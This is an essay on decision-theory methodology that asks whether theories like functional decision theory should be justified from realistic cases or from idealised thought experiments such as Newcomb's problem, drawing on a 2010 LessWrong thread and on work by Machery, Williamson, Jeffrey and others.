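# Should a new decision theory be justified from realistic cases upward, or from idealised thought experiments?

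## The question, and the theories and cases it concerns

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. *A* decision theory is a general rule that picks out the rational option from those available. *Decision Theories*, a primer on the discussion forum LessWrong, treats such a rule as an algorithm that takes the agent's knowledge and goals as input and outputs an action. The rule is normative, meaning that it concerns how an ideally rational agent would choose, while psychology studies how people actually choose.

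Several such rules compete, and philosophers usually argue for one over another with imagined cases, often extreme ones. The most famous involves a being that predicts your choices almost perfectly. Critics of this practice think anyone who proposes a new theory should instead start from decisions that people face, change them step by step toward the extreme cases, and show at which step the old theory fails. This dispute about method is hard to judge without knowing what the theories are and where they disagree.

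### Expected utility

The rival theories all start from the idea that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the total you get by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through an example in which a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing without fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5, and failing with fun −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

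The student could argue that she shouldn't study, because she will either pass or fail, and in both cases she would have more fun not studying. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, and such arguments are often sound. Everyone agrees that this one fails because studying changes the chance of passing. They disagree about whether a dominance argument fails only when the act affects the state of the world, or also when the act is merely evidence about that state.

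### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the following case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. Nothing you do now will change the contents.

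| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks only that you believe the prediction will "almost certainly" be correct. The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that its prediction matches your choice. We assume that R = 99% whichever choice you make, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

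Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the option with the highest expected utility conditional on your having chosen it. It weights each outcome by the probability of the state *given* the act:

EDT: value of act = sum over states of Pr(state | act) × utility(act, state)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Where the act does not cause the state, as in Newcomb's problem, the probability of the state stays the same for every act:

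CDT: value of act = sum over states of Pr(state) × utility(act, state)

(Where the act does influence the state, as with studying and passing, a CDT agent counts that influence. She studies too.)

For an EDT agent, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. A CDT agent starts from some probability p that the opaque box is full. For her, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. She therefore takes both boxes whatever the value of p, and R is not part of the comparison.

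The two theories disagree because a choice can be evidence of something it does not cause. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box holds a million. An evidential theorist thinks this is a good reason to one-box, because nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with a thousand. A causal theorist thinks the aim of choosing is to produce good outcomes, not to get good news. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the causal side with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay you more. The friend will signal that you should take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. Since you know this advice in advance, the argument goes, you should follow it. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without settling it. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by crazy88 and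 a co-author, quotes Nozick's report that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was.

### What timeless and functional decision theory add

Some people think that both standard theories get some cases wrong. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed on LessWrong, starts from the idea that the predictor must have had some model of how you reason, so your choice and the prediction are outputs of more or less the same computation. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, therefore adds computations to the causal diagrams that a CDT agent might use, and represents the decision-maker as one of these computations. The agent decides as if she were choosing that computation's output wherever it occurs.

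Functional decision theory (FDT) grew out of this. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they show the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. The formal change from CDT is small. A CDT agent imagines setting her physical act, updates the act's effects, and holds everything else fixed. An FDT agent imagines setting the output of her decision procedure and updates whatever depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it. In Newcomb's problem this gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one. Unlike an EDT agent, she ignores correlations that do not run through her decision procedure. FDT has a serious gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Nobody has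 a general method for working out what depends on the output of a decision procedure, so the theorist has to supply the diagram by hand for each problem.

### The other cases

Three more cases come up often in this debate. Like Newcomb's problem, they are *Newcomblike*, meaning that your choice correlates with, but does not cause, something that matters to you.

In the **smoking lesion**, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. You would enjoy smoking, but would much rather not have cancer. An EDT agent refrains because smoking is evidence that they have the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because abstaining would not change whether they already have the lesion, which contains no model of their reasoning.

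In the **Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy**, you and an exact psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor, and the theories divide in the same way, with CDT agents defecting and EDT and FDT agents cooperating.

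In **Parfit's hitchhiker**, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are stranded in a desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to town only if you will pay once you get there. After you arrive, paying neither causes your rescue nor gives you new evidence about it, so CDT and EDT agents would keep their money. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent pays, because she treats her decision in town and the driver's forecast of it as depending on the same procedure.

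| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Copy dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | refuse | refuse | pay |

This table is a large part of the argument for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by the utility its followers achieve on average. By that measure, an FDT agent does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent in the smoking lesion, and both in the desert. They also point out that the three theories must agree whenever everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it. The student's exam is such a case, and most decisions appear to be too. Anyone who wants to show that a new theory is better therefore has to use other cases. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*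 (published online in 2022), similarly argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions cannot decide between CDT and EDT.

### The demand of September 2010

In September 2010, in part 3 of that month's open thread on LessWrong, where people were discussing TDT and its relatives, a commenter complained that the cases against CDT all rest on extremes that never happen: a superbeing with perfect foresight, a mind reader who knows for certain whether you will keep a promise, a copy that is sure to choose as you do. The commenter proposed starting with a null version of each case, in which nobody disputes CDT. For Newcomb's problem, that means a predictor who merely guesses, so that R = 50%. One would then raise R until CDT ran into trouble, and work out what had changed. The commenter would not accept a new paradigm of decision theory without an argument that would "start in the middle, with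 situations that do happen", move gradually towards the extremes, and show along the way why the new theory is needed.

If the complaint is only that the predictor is perfect, it is easy to answer. One reply was that a mind reader with 75% accuracy is already good enough to justify paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The same reply included the point that it doesn't matter that you will never face Newcomb's problem, or even have good grounds to believe that you do. On this view, a theory that wins in the reasonable cases, and whose recommendations don't change abruptly as the predictor improves, will also recommend one-boxing at the limit, so the verdict is "just an implication of having a good decision theory".

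This concedes more to the commenter than it seems to. If one-boxing at the extreme is merely a consequence of a good theory, it cannot also be evidence for that theory. The evidence has to come from the 75% cases, which is more or less where the commenter wanted to look for it. The two still disagree about whether those cases favour a new theory. A causal theorist will say that they don't, because the CDT calculation above contains no R, so the argument for taking the extra $1,000 is exactly as strong at 75% as at 99%.

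It is also unclear what would count as needing a new theory. A CDT agent who knows she will meet the predictor, before it has made its forecast, has good causal reasons to bind herself to one-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a milder concession: a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, while insisting that the act itself is irrational. Someone in the thread also asked whether CDT plus keeping your commitments, or CDT plus cooperating with yourself, is really a new theory or only a small extension of ordinary reasoning. One answer was that CDT is a definite piece of mathematics that gives bad results, and that people want another piece of mathematics that doesn't. That answer is fair, but someone content with the patched version of CDT could follow the commenter's reasoning to the end without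 seeing a need to replace it.

### Two readings of the demand

One can read the commenter's demand as a condition for accepting a new theory. On this reading, we need not accept the theory until someone produces a chain of cases that starts from an ordinary decision and proceeds by small changes to a case where the old theory visibly fails. A theory that does better only in cases far from ordinary decisions does not meet the condition, however well it does there. This is a strong claim about evidence. If the old theory is wrong only in cases that nobody can reach by small steps from ordinary life, anyone who imposes the condition will keep believing a false theory.

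The demand can also be taken, much more modestly, as advice on how to find a theory. Starting with the guessing predictor and changing one thing at a time shows which feature of the case makes the difference, whereas someone who starts with the extreme case may build a complicated solution to a peculiarity of the example. A person can follow this advice and still accept a theory that its inventor reached by a quite different route, provided the theory has enough else in its favour.

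The commenter seems to have meant both a condition for accepting a new theory and advice about how to find one. The commenter refuses to adopt a new paradigm "unless" a requirement is met, which is a condition for acceptance. Elsewhere in the thread, though, the commenter complains that inventing solutions for extreme scenarios is not "a reliable way to arrive at the correct general form of decision theory", which concerns discovery. The distinction matters because an objection to one may not apply to the other. For example, the fact that many good theories began with a wild thought experiment counts against the advice but has no direct bearing on the condition.

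People hold one of three positions on this question of method. Some start from realistic cases and accept a new theory only if the need for it shows as the cases become more extreme. Others start from idealised cases, because they think a decision theory has to be right about every possible decision and that extreme cases show the differences between theories most clearly. A third group distrusts verdicts on all cases, including realistic ones, and would judge a theory by the reasons behind it or by its results.

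## The case for starting from situations that occur

Someone who wants to justify a new decision theory from situations that occur can give four reasons. Many theories fit any one extreme case, people may judge such cases badly, the cases may not make sense, and working on them takes time away from real problems. The 2010 commenter raised the first and last of these. The second and third come from academic philosophers, who were not writing about TDT or FDT.

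### Many theories fit the same case

Anyone willing to add exceptions to a rule can make it give the right answer in any list of cases. EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. So does a rule that follows CDT unless someone has filled a box according to a forecast of your choice, in which case it recommends taking only that box. The rule is silly, but even if you are certain that taking one box is right, Newcomb's problem gives you no reason to reject it. Nor does the smoking lesion, where the rule recommends smoking, as CDT and FDT do. Parfit's hitchhiker would require one more exception.

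In the 2010 thread, people argued about this by analogy with physics. Defenders of the extreme cases could point to relativity. Newton's mechanics and Einstein's give almost the same answers at everyday speeds, and thinking about what happens near the speed of light shows where Newton's goes wrong, even though nobody travels that fast. In this analogy, CDT is like Newton's mechanics, and Newcomb's problem is like a thought experiment near light speed. The commenter anticipated this and offered another analogy, from particle physics. A very large number of theories reduce to the standard model (the well-tested theory of the known particles) at low energies but differ from it at high ones. Physicists can't work out which of these theories is true from thought experiments about high energies. They have to run real experiments, starting at low energy and gradually increasing it.

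Someone replied that thought experiments can at least rule out theories that are incoherent or clearly wrong. CDT seems to do badly in the extreme case, they argued, so we should use another theory if it does better there and no worse in normal cases. They also thought the comparison with particle physics fails. Physicists start with low energies only because high energies are hard to reach, and they would test their theories at high energies directly if they could do so safely. Decision problems are mathematics, where a thought experiment and a real experiment are the same thing, so anyone can examine the extreme case immediately. How closely real people and situations resemble that case is a separate question for economists, sociologists and psychologists.

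This reply is right that one-boxers end up far richer on average, and no experiment is needed to show it. But causal theorists accept this. They say that the one-boxers were lucky enough to face fuller boxes, and that each of them still left $1,000 behind. The dispute is over whether a theory should be judged by its average winnings, and no calculation inside the game settles that. Nobody has proved that two-boxing is irrational, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson points out that in mathematics a single counterexample refutes a claim only once someone has proved that it is a counterexample (*Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, 2023, a draft chapter for *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, 2025).

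The commenter's comparison has a similar gap. Physicists get new detector readings when they raise the energy, but a philosopher who raises a predictor's accuracy from 50% to 60% to 75% gets only more cases to have opinions about. The commenter considered a version of the game with real people and real money, but would have been wary of concluding from the one-boxers' winnings that TDT is correct. The human predictor may succeed only because both players know TDT and coordinate through concepts they share.

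So underdetermination is a good reason not to rest a theory on one extreme case, but not a reason to prefer ordinary cases, which rule out even fewer theories.

### Whether people judge unusual cases well

A better reason to prefer ordinary cases would be that people judge them better. In *Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds*, a summary of his 2017 book of that name, Machery (2018) argues that philosophers should give up the "method of cases", roughly the use of thought experiments to find out what must be true of things like knowledge or causation. Experimenters have found that judgements about such cases often differ between demographic groups and can shift with trivial changes of wording.

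According to Machery, as LSE's *Book Review* (2017) explains his view, rival theories agree about everyday cases, so philosophers have to test them on cases that separate features which normally go together, and this separation makes the judgements unreliable. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, list the three "disturbing characteristics" he has in mind. A case may describe a situation that ordinary life gives us no practice in judging, separate features that we use together as a rule of thumb, or include incidental details that sway us.

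Newcomb's problem certainly separates evidence from causation, which usually go together. In ordinary life, the act that is the best evidence of a good result is nearly always the act that helps to bring it about. For example, students who study tend to pass because studying helps them. Someone who has only faced such choices has never had to learn whether she was following the evidence or the causes. Machery has said that his conclusion covers all cases with the disturbing characteristics, though it allows for exceptions, and it is hard to see why Newcomb's problem would be one.

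By his test, people's answers are unreliable if an irrelevant variable, demographic or presentational, influences them and the answers of the whole population are close to chance. Hawke and Schoonen illustrate this with a population that is half conservative and half liberal. If every conservative answers no and every liberal answers yes, the population splits 50/50, and someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which half to trust. If 80% of the conservatives and all the liberals answer yes, 90% of the population answers yes, and the difference between the groups does little harm.

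The people Nozick asked about Newcomb's problem split almost evenly, so the total looks close to chance. It is less clear whether something irrelevant causes the split. One possible cause is uncertainty itself, which may incline people towards one-boxing. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) cites work by Shafir and Tversky (1992) on this possibility. If uncertainty has this effect, some one-boxers are reacting to not knowing what is in the box rather than applying a principle about evidence.

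But the even split on Newcomb's problem also makes Machery's argument less damaging here than elsewhere. In a Gettier case, someone has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. Hawke and Schoonen report a survey of over 2,000 people in which about 80% gave the standard verdict on one of these cases, with rates between 70% and 90% across 23 countries. Philosophers use that verdict as data, so they lose evidence if a critic undermines it. They have no agreed verdict on Newcomb's problem to lose. A one-boxer's intuition would not persuade a two-boxer anyway, and Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on average winnings than on intuition.

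Machery holds that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know that it elicits reliable judgements. This applies to the judgement that you should obviously take the extra $1,000 as much as to the opposite judgement. So anyone who keeps CDT because the verdicts are unreliable needs another reason to treat CDT as the default. Its good record in ordinary decisions isn't a sufficient reason, because EDT and FDT share that record.

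Some philosophers think Machery's argument is too strong. Strohminger, in a review also titled *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, points out that Machery's claims about what the surveys show may themselves be judgements about cases, which his rule would then forbid. Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, objects that we often judge unusual things without difficulty. For example, nobody has met an orange elephant, but if a room holds two pink elephants, one orange and one grey, and seven orange ones walk in, everyone can work out that eight of them are orange.

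Hawke and Schoonen more usefully suggest breaking an unusual case into mundane parts and judging each part separately. In their main example, a man phones a hospital and hears that it has admitted a patient with his wife's name. The patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital across town. We can judge separately that the phone call gave him no information about his wife and that his belief that she is in hospital is true. Both judgements are easy, and together they give the standard verdict that he has a true belief without knowledge.

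Newcomb's problem has mundane parts too. Someone who is good at reading people makes a forecast, puts money in a box or doesn't, and then leaves the box alone. The two boxes together obviously hold more than the opaque one alone. It is just as easy to judge that you would rather get what one-boxers usually get than what two-boxers usually get. In the hospital story the two judgements can be combined, but here they support opposite acts, and judging the parts more carefully doesn't settle which of them should guide your choice. This suggests that strangeness isn't the main source of the trouble, and that replacing the superbeing with a shrewd acquaintance wouldn't remove it.

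### Fitting a theory to mistaken verdicts

Williamson's worry differs from Machery's, and it holds even if most verdicts are right. Philosophers often treat one widely accepted verdict as enough to refute a theory. Williamson calls this method *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Alexander and Weinberg (2014), because a single mistaken verdict can lead everyone to discard a true theory permanently.

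FDT matches four of the verdicts in the previous section's table. Suppose each of those four has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so someone who rejects every theory that misses any of them has about a 34% chance of rejecting the true one.

Trying to match all the data also produces bad theories, which Williamson explains with an example from curve-fitting. If a scientist measures a quantity y at n different values of x, she can always find a polynomial

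y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ

that passes exactly through all n points, because it has n coefficients to adjust. If one measurement was wrong, the curve goes through the wrong point as well, and the perfect fit hides the mistake. New measurements almost certainly miss the curve. She can then find a longer polynomial that fits these too, but it will probably do no better with the next batch. Scientists call this overfitting. They usually accept a looser fit in exchange for a simpler curve, partly because bad measurements then stand out.

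FDT is a single short rule, but it may still be overfitted, because the theorist draws its diagrams by hand. If she already knows which verdict she wants, she can usually draw a diagram that gives it, and this freedom allows overfitting much as extra coefficients do in a statistical model. CDT agents need diagrams too, but experiments can test the causal claims in them, such as whether smoking causes cancer. It is much less clear what would test a claim that two processes are instances of the same decision procedure.

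The risk of overfitting to a verdict depends on who accepts it. According to Williamson, philosophers normally accept a verdict only if most of those whose work it affects find it independently persuasive. The one-box verdict has never met that standard, so the profession as a whole has had little chance to overfit to it. Williamson adds that some smaller communities may admit only people who share the received verdicts on a few key cases. In the 2010 thread, someone listed one-boxing among the criteria that a new theory should satisfy. People who build a theory to such a list run the risk of overfitting that Williamson describes.

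He doesn't think philosophers should give up thought experiments, any more than scientists should give up experiments because some go wrong. He points out that scientists may treat an apparent counterexample to an established theory as an anomaly until someone finds a theory that handles it along with the other data. A causal theorist who is drawn to one-boxing could reasonably treat that intuition the same way.

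Williamson's work also raises a problem for the commenter. One of the rules of thumb that he thinks mislead us is the *persistence heuristic*, by which we treat small changes as if they didn't matter. It leads us to agree, grain after grain, that taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Building up from ordinary cases also proceeds by small changes. Someone who starts with a guessing predictor, judges correctly that she should take both boxes, and then raises the accuracy by one percentage point at a time may keep her verdict all the way to 100% because no single step seemed important. Someone who starts at 100%, judges that she should take only one box, and works down may keep that verdict almost until the predictor is guessing. Small steps help to show which feature of a case matters, but they don't guarantee better judgement at the end.

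### Whether the cases make sense

The objections so far assume that Newcomb's problem is a proper question with an answer, which some philosophers doubt. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything the problem's description seems meant to convey. He wrote that the situation "simply cannot occur" (quoted by the blogger thiagovscoelho).

We could explain the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem in several ways, but each contradicts part of the problem's description: that the contents of the box are fixed, that you have a choice, or that the predictor is almost always right. If the predictor sees the future, your choice affects what it put in the box, and a CDT agent would take one box too. The same is true if it cheats, say by emptying the box as you reach for both. If it reads your character, and your character settles what you will do, it is too late to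 ask what you should do. (According to Neal, Mackie called the question "idle" in that situation.) If your character only inclines you one way, you do have a choice, but the predictor will sometimes be wrong about you.

The natural response is to assume a less accurate predictor. Mackie softened his position for choices that character doesn't rigidly determine, and EDT and CDT still disagree when R is 75%. Neal thinks a predictor accurate enough for them to disagree could exist. Bermúdez (2018) wasn't convinced that Mackie had covered every possibility, though he challenged anyone who takes the problem seriously to describe a real case in full. Mackie's argument therefore bears mainly on the version of the problem with a near-perfect predictor.

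Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that the usual description of Newcomb's problem leaves out probabilities that EDT needs. Calling the predictor "almost always right" may mean only that most of its predictions come true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 players take one box and 900 take both. A predictor with no skill that forecasts two boxes for everybody is right about 900 players, and so is one that correctly forecasts 90% of each group. But the first is wrong about every player who takes one box.

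| | No skill | Skilled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy overall | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy for one-boxers | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy for two-boxers | 100% | 90% |
| EDT value of one box | $0 | $900,000 |
| EDT value of both | $1,000 | $101,000 |

Both predictors are right 900 times in 1,000, but an EDT agent takes both boxes against the unskilled one and one box against the skilled one. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine what EDT recommends, and Levi was right that a description that gives only this figure is incomplete. Neal answers this by defining R as the accuracy *given each choice*, which measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people one-box. This gives EDT all the numbers it needs, so Levi's complaint no longer applies.

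Richard Jeffrey made nearly the opposite complaint. His book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) had set out the rule that EDT follows. In a later text, Jeffrey, in *Decision*, argues that Newcomb problems seem ill posed because they give the agent too many probabilities. Let A be taking both boxes and B the opaque box being empty. Write p for Pr(B | A), p′ for Pr(B | not A), and q for Pr(A | B). Then

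Pr(A) / Pr(not A) = q p′ / ((1 − q) p)

Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts 90% of two-boxers and 90% of one-boxers, and that 90% of its two-box forecasts come true. Then p = 0.9, p′ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and the ratio is 1, so you have a 50% chance of taking both boxes before you have thought about it. Making up your mind means moving that probability towards 0 or 1, so p, p′ and q can't all stay fixed while you deliberate. If the probability reaches 99% and p and p′ stay the same, q rises to about 99.9% and only about 8% of one-box forecasts come true.

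Defining R as accuracy given each choice also helps here, because it fixes p and p′ and leaves q free to change as you make up your mind. Jeffrey says ordinary decision problems work this way.

Jeffrey has a deeper doubt that this definition doesn't remove. He considers a smoker who believes that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to get cancer, a hypothesis the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s. People with the bad form of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, compared with 50% and 1% for people with the good form. She thinks there is a 30% chance she has the bad form. Her probability of cancer is then 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, so continuing is bad news. But if she learned which form she had, her risk would be 20% or 1% whatever she did. As she thinks about her situation, the probabilities given the gene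 stay constant, while those given the act change. Jeffrey concludes that she is finding out what her genes have inclined her to do, and that "there is no decision left" for her to make. He compares Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase, where each step looks fine but the whole couldn't exist.

Jeffrey had earlier accepted Newcomb problems as real decision problems, with two-boxing as the solution. He had something to gain from changing his mind, because they seriously challenged the theory in his 1965 book, and he thought conditional expected utility was adequate if they were set aside.

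To answer Jeffrey, a defender of Newcomb's problem has to add that R stays the same whatever else you know about yourself, including how your deliberation is going. Neal makes this condition explicit. R must not change because you hated your decision theory course, feel an initial pull towards one box, or have just remembered Nozick's arguments for taking both. For realistic cases, he lets the probability vary slightly around R. Whether any predictor meets this condition depends on how it makes its predictions, so stipulating a high R is not enough to answer Jeffrey.

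The blogger thiagovscoelho concludes that nobody could rationally believe they face Newcomb's problem. The blogger argues that to be confident you will act as predicted, you must know both the prediction and the act, or know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses your deliberation, you have no choice to make, and if your deliberation makes a difference, you can't be confident of a match beforehand. That last step doesn't seem to follow, because you can know that a friend guesses your restaurant order nine times out of ten and still be deciding what to eat. The blogger could reply that the friend might guess less accurately once you start reasoning about the guess, but whether that happens depends on the friend.

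These objections have little to do with how extreme a case is. Jeffrey's doubt applies as much to the smoking gene, which involves no superbeing, as to Newcomb's problem, so anyone who starts from realistic cases will have to answer it too. The advantage of starting with them is that it is harder to leave out an explanation of how the correlation arises.

### The cost of fictitious problems

The commenter also worried about wasting time on fictitious problems instead of the real difficulties of using expected utility in practice. Someone has to rank all the possible outcomes, model an uncertain world and find a way to compute the answer. Knowing how to deal with a driver who reads minds doesn't make any of this easier. The commenter doubted that the new theories would help even with practical coordination problems.

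Some people who use Newcomb's problem agree that it is fictitious. Arif Ahmed, who has written at length on EDT, calls it science fiction that no real person will ever face, even when the predictor is only 90% accurate. Neal blames the long deadlock over the problem on a failure to think about it concretely. Machery recommends that philosophers in general set aside questions that only such cases could settle and turn to more modest work, such as analysing and improving our concepts.

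Strohminger replies that Machery's programme is at least as ambitious as the work it would replace. We would need to know a good deal about knowledge to find out whether our concept of it serves us well, so we would be doing epistemology again. A decision theorist who turns to real coordination problems could face a similar difficulty. If two people reason alike and each knows it, she has to settle the old dispute over whether one of them should treat their own choice as evidence of the other's. The cost argument depends heavily on how often this happens in real life, which is an empirical question.

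The argument also concerns only what to work on. Finding out whether CDT is true may be a waste of time, but that wouldn't make it true. Building up from realistic cases takes more work than presenting an extreme case, which needs only a paragraph and some arithmetic. For each disputed case, someone has to describe an ordinary version, choose which feature to change, and explain how the correlation arises at every step.

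### Caution or a ban

These arguments can't simply be added together, because they rest on conflicting views of what is wrong with extreme cases. A critic who says that many theories fit the one-box verdict is granting that verdict for the sake of argument. Machery would have us withhold it, and Jeffrey thinks the case involves no decision at all. Someone unsure which of them is right could still give some weight to each, and so trust extreme cases less.

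A critic would need nearly the strongest form of Machery's conclusion to justify a ban on verdicts about unusual cases. The ban would also do little to help the commenter, because ordinary cases don't separate CDT from its rivals, so no remaining verdict would favour CDT over EDT or FDT. And the commenter's step-by-step method only works if people can judge the unusual cases near its end well enough to notice when the old theory fails.

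The case for caution about extreme cases is much stronger. A single verdict on an extreme case shouldn't be enough to reject a theory or choose its successor, particularly when half the people asked disagree with it. A theorist who adds something to her theory to capture such a verdict should be able to show that it is needed for something else. Anyone who describes a case with a predictor should state how accurate the predictor is given each choice, and explain how it works in enough detail for others to check that this accuracy still holds once the agent deliberates.

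Even Machery, in his post *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, doesn't object to cases that merely prompt people to theorise. So nothing here counts against using Newcomb's problem to find a theory. None of the four arguments is strong enough to support the commenter's condition for accepting a new theory, either. They limit how much an extreme verdict can support a theory, but the theory might have other support.

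## The case for starting from idealised cases

Someone who distrusts extreme cases still needs a way to tell decision theories apart. People who start from idealised cases think ordinary decisions rarely provide one, because too many things influence each decision at once.

### Removing everything but one factor

Suppose you want something from a shop but have no cash, so you promise to pay tomorrow. The shopkeeper will let you take it only if he believes you, and you are a bad liar. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT* gave this example to show that people can face something like Newcomb's problem without a superbeing. It is even closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, so it seems a CDT agent wouldn't go back to pay once she had the goods.

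In practice she probably would. She may want to use the shop again, worry about gossip, or feel sorry for the shopkeeper. These are all good causal reasons to pay, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents all pay, and we learn nothing about which theory is right. To separate the theories, we would have to suppose that the shop closes for good tonight, that nobody will ever hear about the debt, and that she won't feel guilty. By then the story is nearly as artificial as the one about the desert. In the abstract of a talk called *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, Briggs argues that real cases where the rules disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem's description.

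The two methods seem closer here than their supporters suggest. Someone who starts from the shop case and changes one thing at a time removes the same factors as someone who starts from the desert case, and arrives at the same idealised case.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares this kind of idealisation to a drug trial. A researcher varies the treatment, measures the disease, and controls for everything else that could affect it. A decision theorist varies the act or the theory, measures how well the agent does, and controls by stipulation for other influences, such as how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

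Commenters on the TDT post disagreed about whether this is worth doing. One called Newcomblike problems the wrong place to test decision theories, and wanted people to write the theories out formally, program them and try them on real problems. Another replied that Newcomb's problem exposes a flaw in CDT that would be much harder to find that way, however many real problems one tried. The critic answered that humans became intelligent without facing such problems, and that nobody had shown the new theories could handle even an easy question like what to have for lunch.

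The shop example supports the defender. If CDT goes wrong only when nobody's reputation is at stake, tests that put reputations at stake won't reveal the error. The critic's point about lunch, like the earlier worry about wasted time, doesn't bear on whether CDT is true.

But isolating a factor doesn't tell us which factor we should have isolated. Greene shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist who can predict your choices stops you on the way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday he put $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Accepting corresponds to taking both boxes. We could run at least three experiments on this case:

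| What we vary | What we do about the deposit | Who ends up richer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act | Hold it fixed | People who accept, by $1,000 |
| The act | Let it vary with the prediction | People who refuse, on average |
| The agent's decision theory | Let it vary with the prediction | People whose theory recommends refusing, on average |

A causal theorist thinks the top row measures rationality, and an evidential theorist thinks the middle row does. Greene thinks people who would refuse even after seeing the bank balance have the bottom row in mind. All three experiments are well controlled, but we can't tell from their results which of them measures rationality.

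Asking people to ignore something is also different from controlling for it. A researcher can make sure that both groups of patients are the same age, but a philosopher who writes "nobody will ever know that you defected" can only hope that her readers take this into account. Some may still answer from habits formed in situations where people usually do find out.

### One possible counterexample

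A second argument is that if a decision theory claims to cover every decision, a single possible case where it gives bad advice refutes it, even if nobody ever faces that case. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He thinks it doesn't matter much whether Newcomb problems could easily arise in a world like ours, provided we clearly understand what facing one would involve. A coherent scenario in which evidential decision theory (EDT) gives clearly bad advice would be enough to create a problem for the theory.

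Decision theories seem meant to cover every decision. The formulas for CDT and EDT accept any probabilities and utilities, however strange. More importantly, the probabilities are the agent's own, so what matters is what she believes about her situation. As Schwarz points out, an agent faces Newcomb's problem if she believes that someone has predicted her choice, whether or not anyone has.

He describes how someone might come to believe this. You have just swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque one, and tells you that your winnings will go to your favourite charity. He says that he gave you the same pill and the same choice yesterday, and that he put $1,000 in the opaque box today only if you took that box alone yesterday. You have watched him do this with other people, and he was right about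 them every time. Those people could be paid actors, and the experimenter needn't have predicted anything. Schwarz thinks many people would still be more than 80% confident that the story was true. A theory of rational choice should cover the decision they face.

An economist, for example, could reply that she uses CDT only as a tool for studying markets and claims nothing about memory pills or superbeings. Newcomb's problem would then be no more a counterexample than the behaviour of light is to a theory of tides. This is a reasonable position, but she has to say where the tool stops working. The obvious boundary is where somebody has based a prediction on how she makes decisions, and she would be unlikely to have thought of that boundary without cases like Newcomb's problem.

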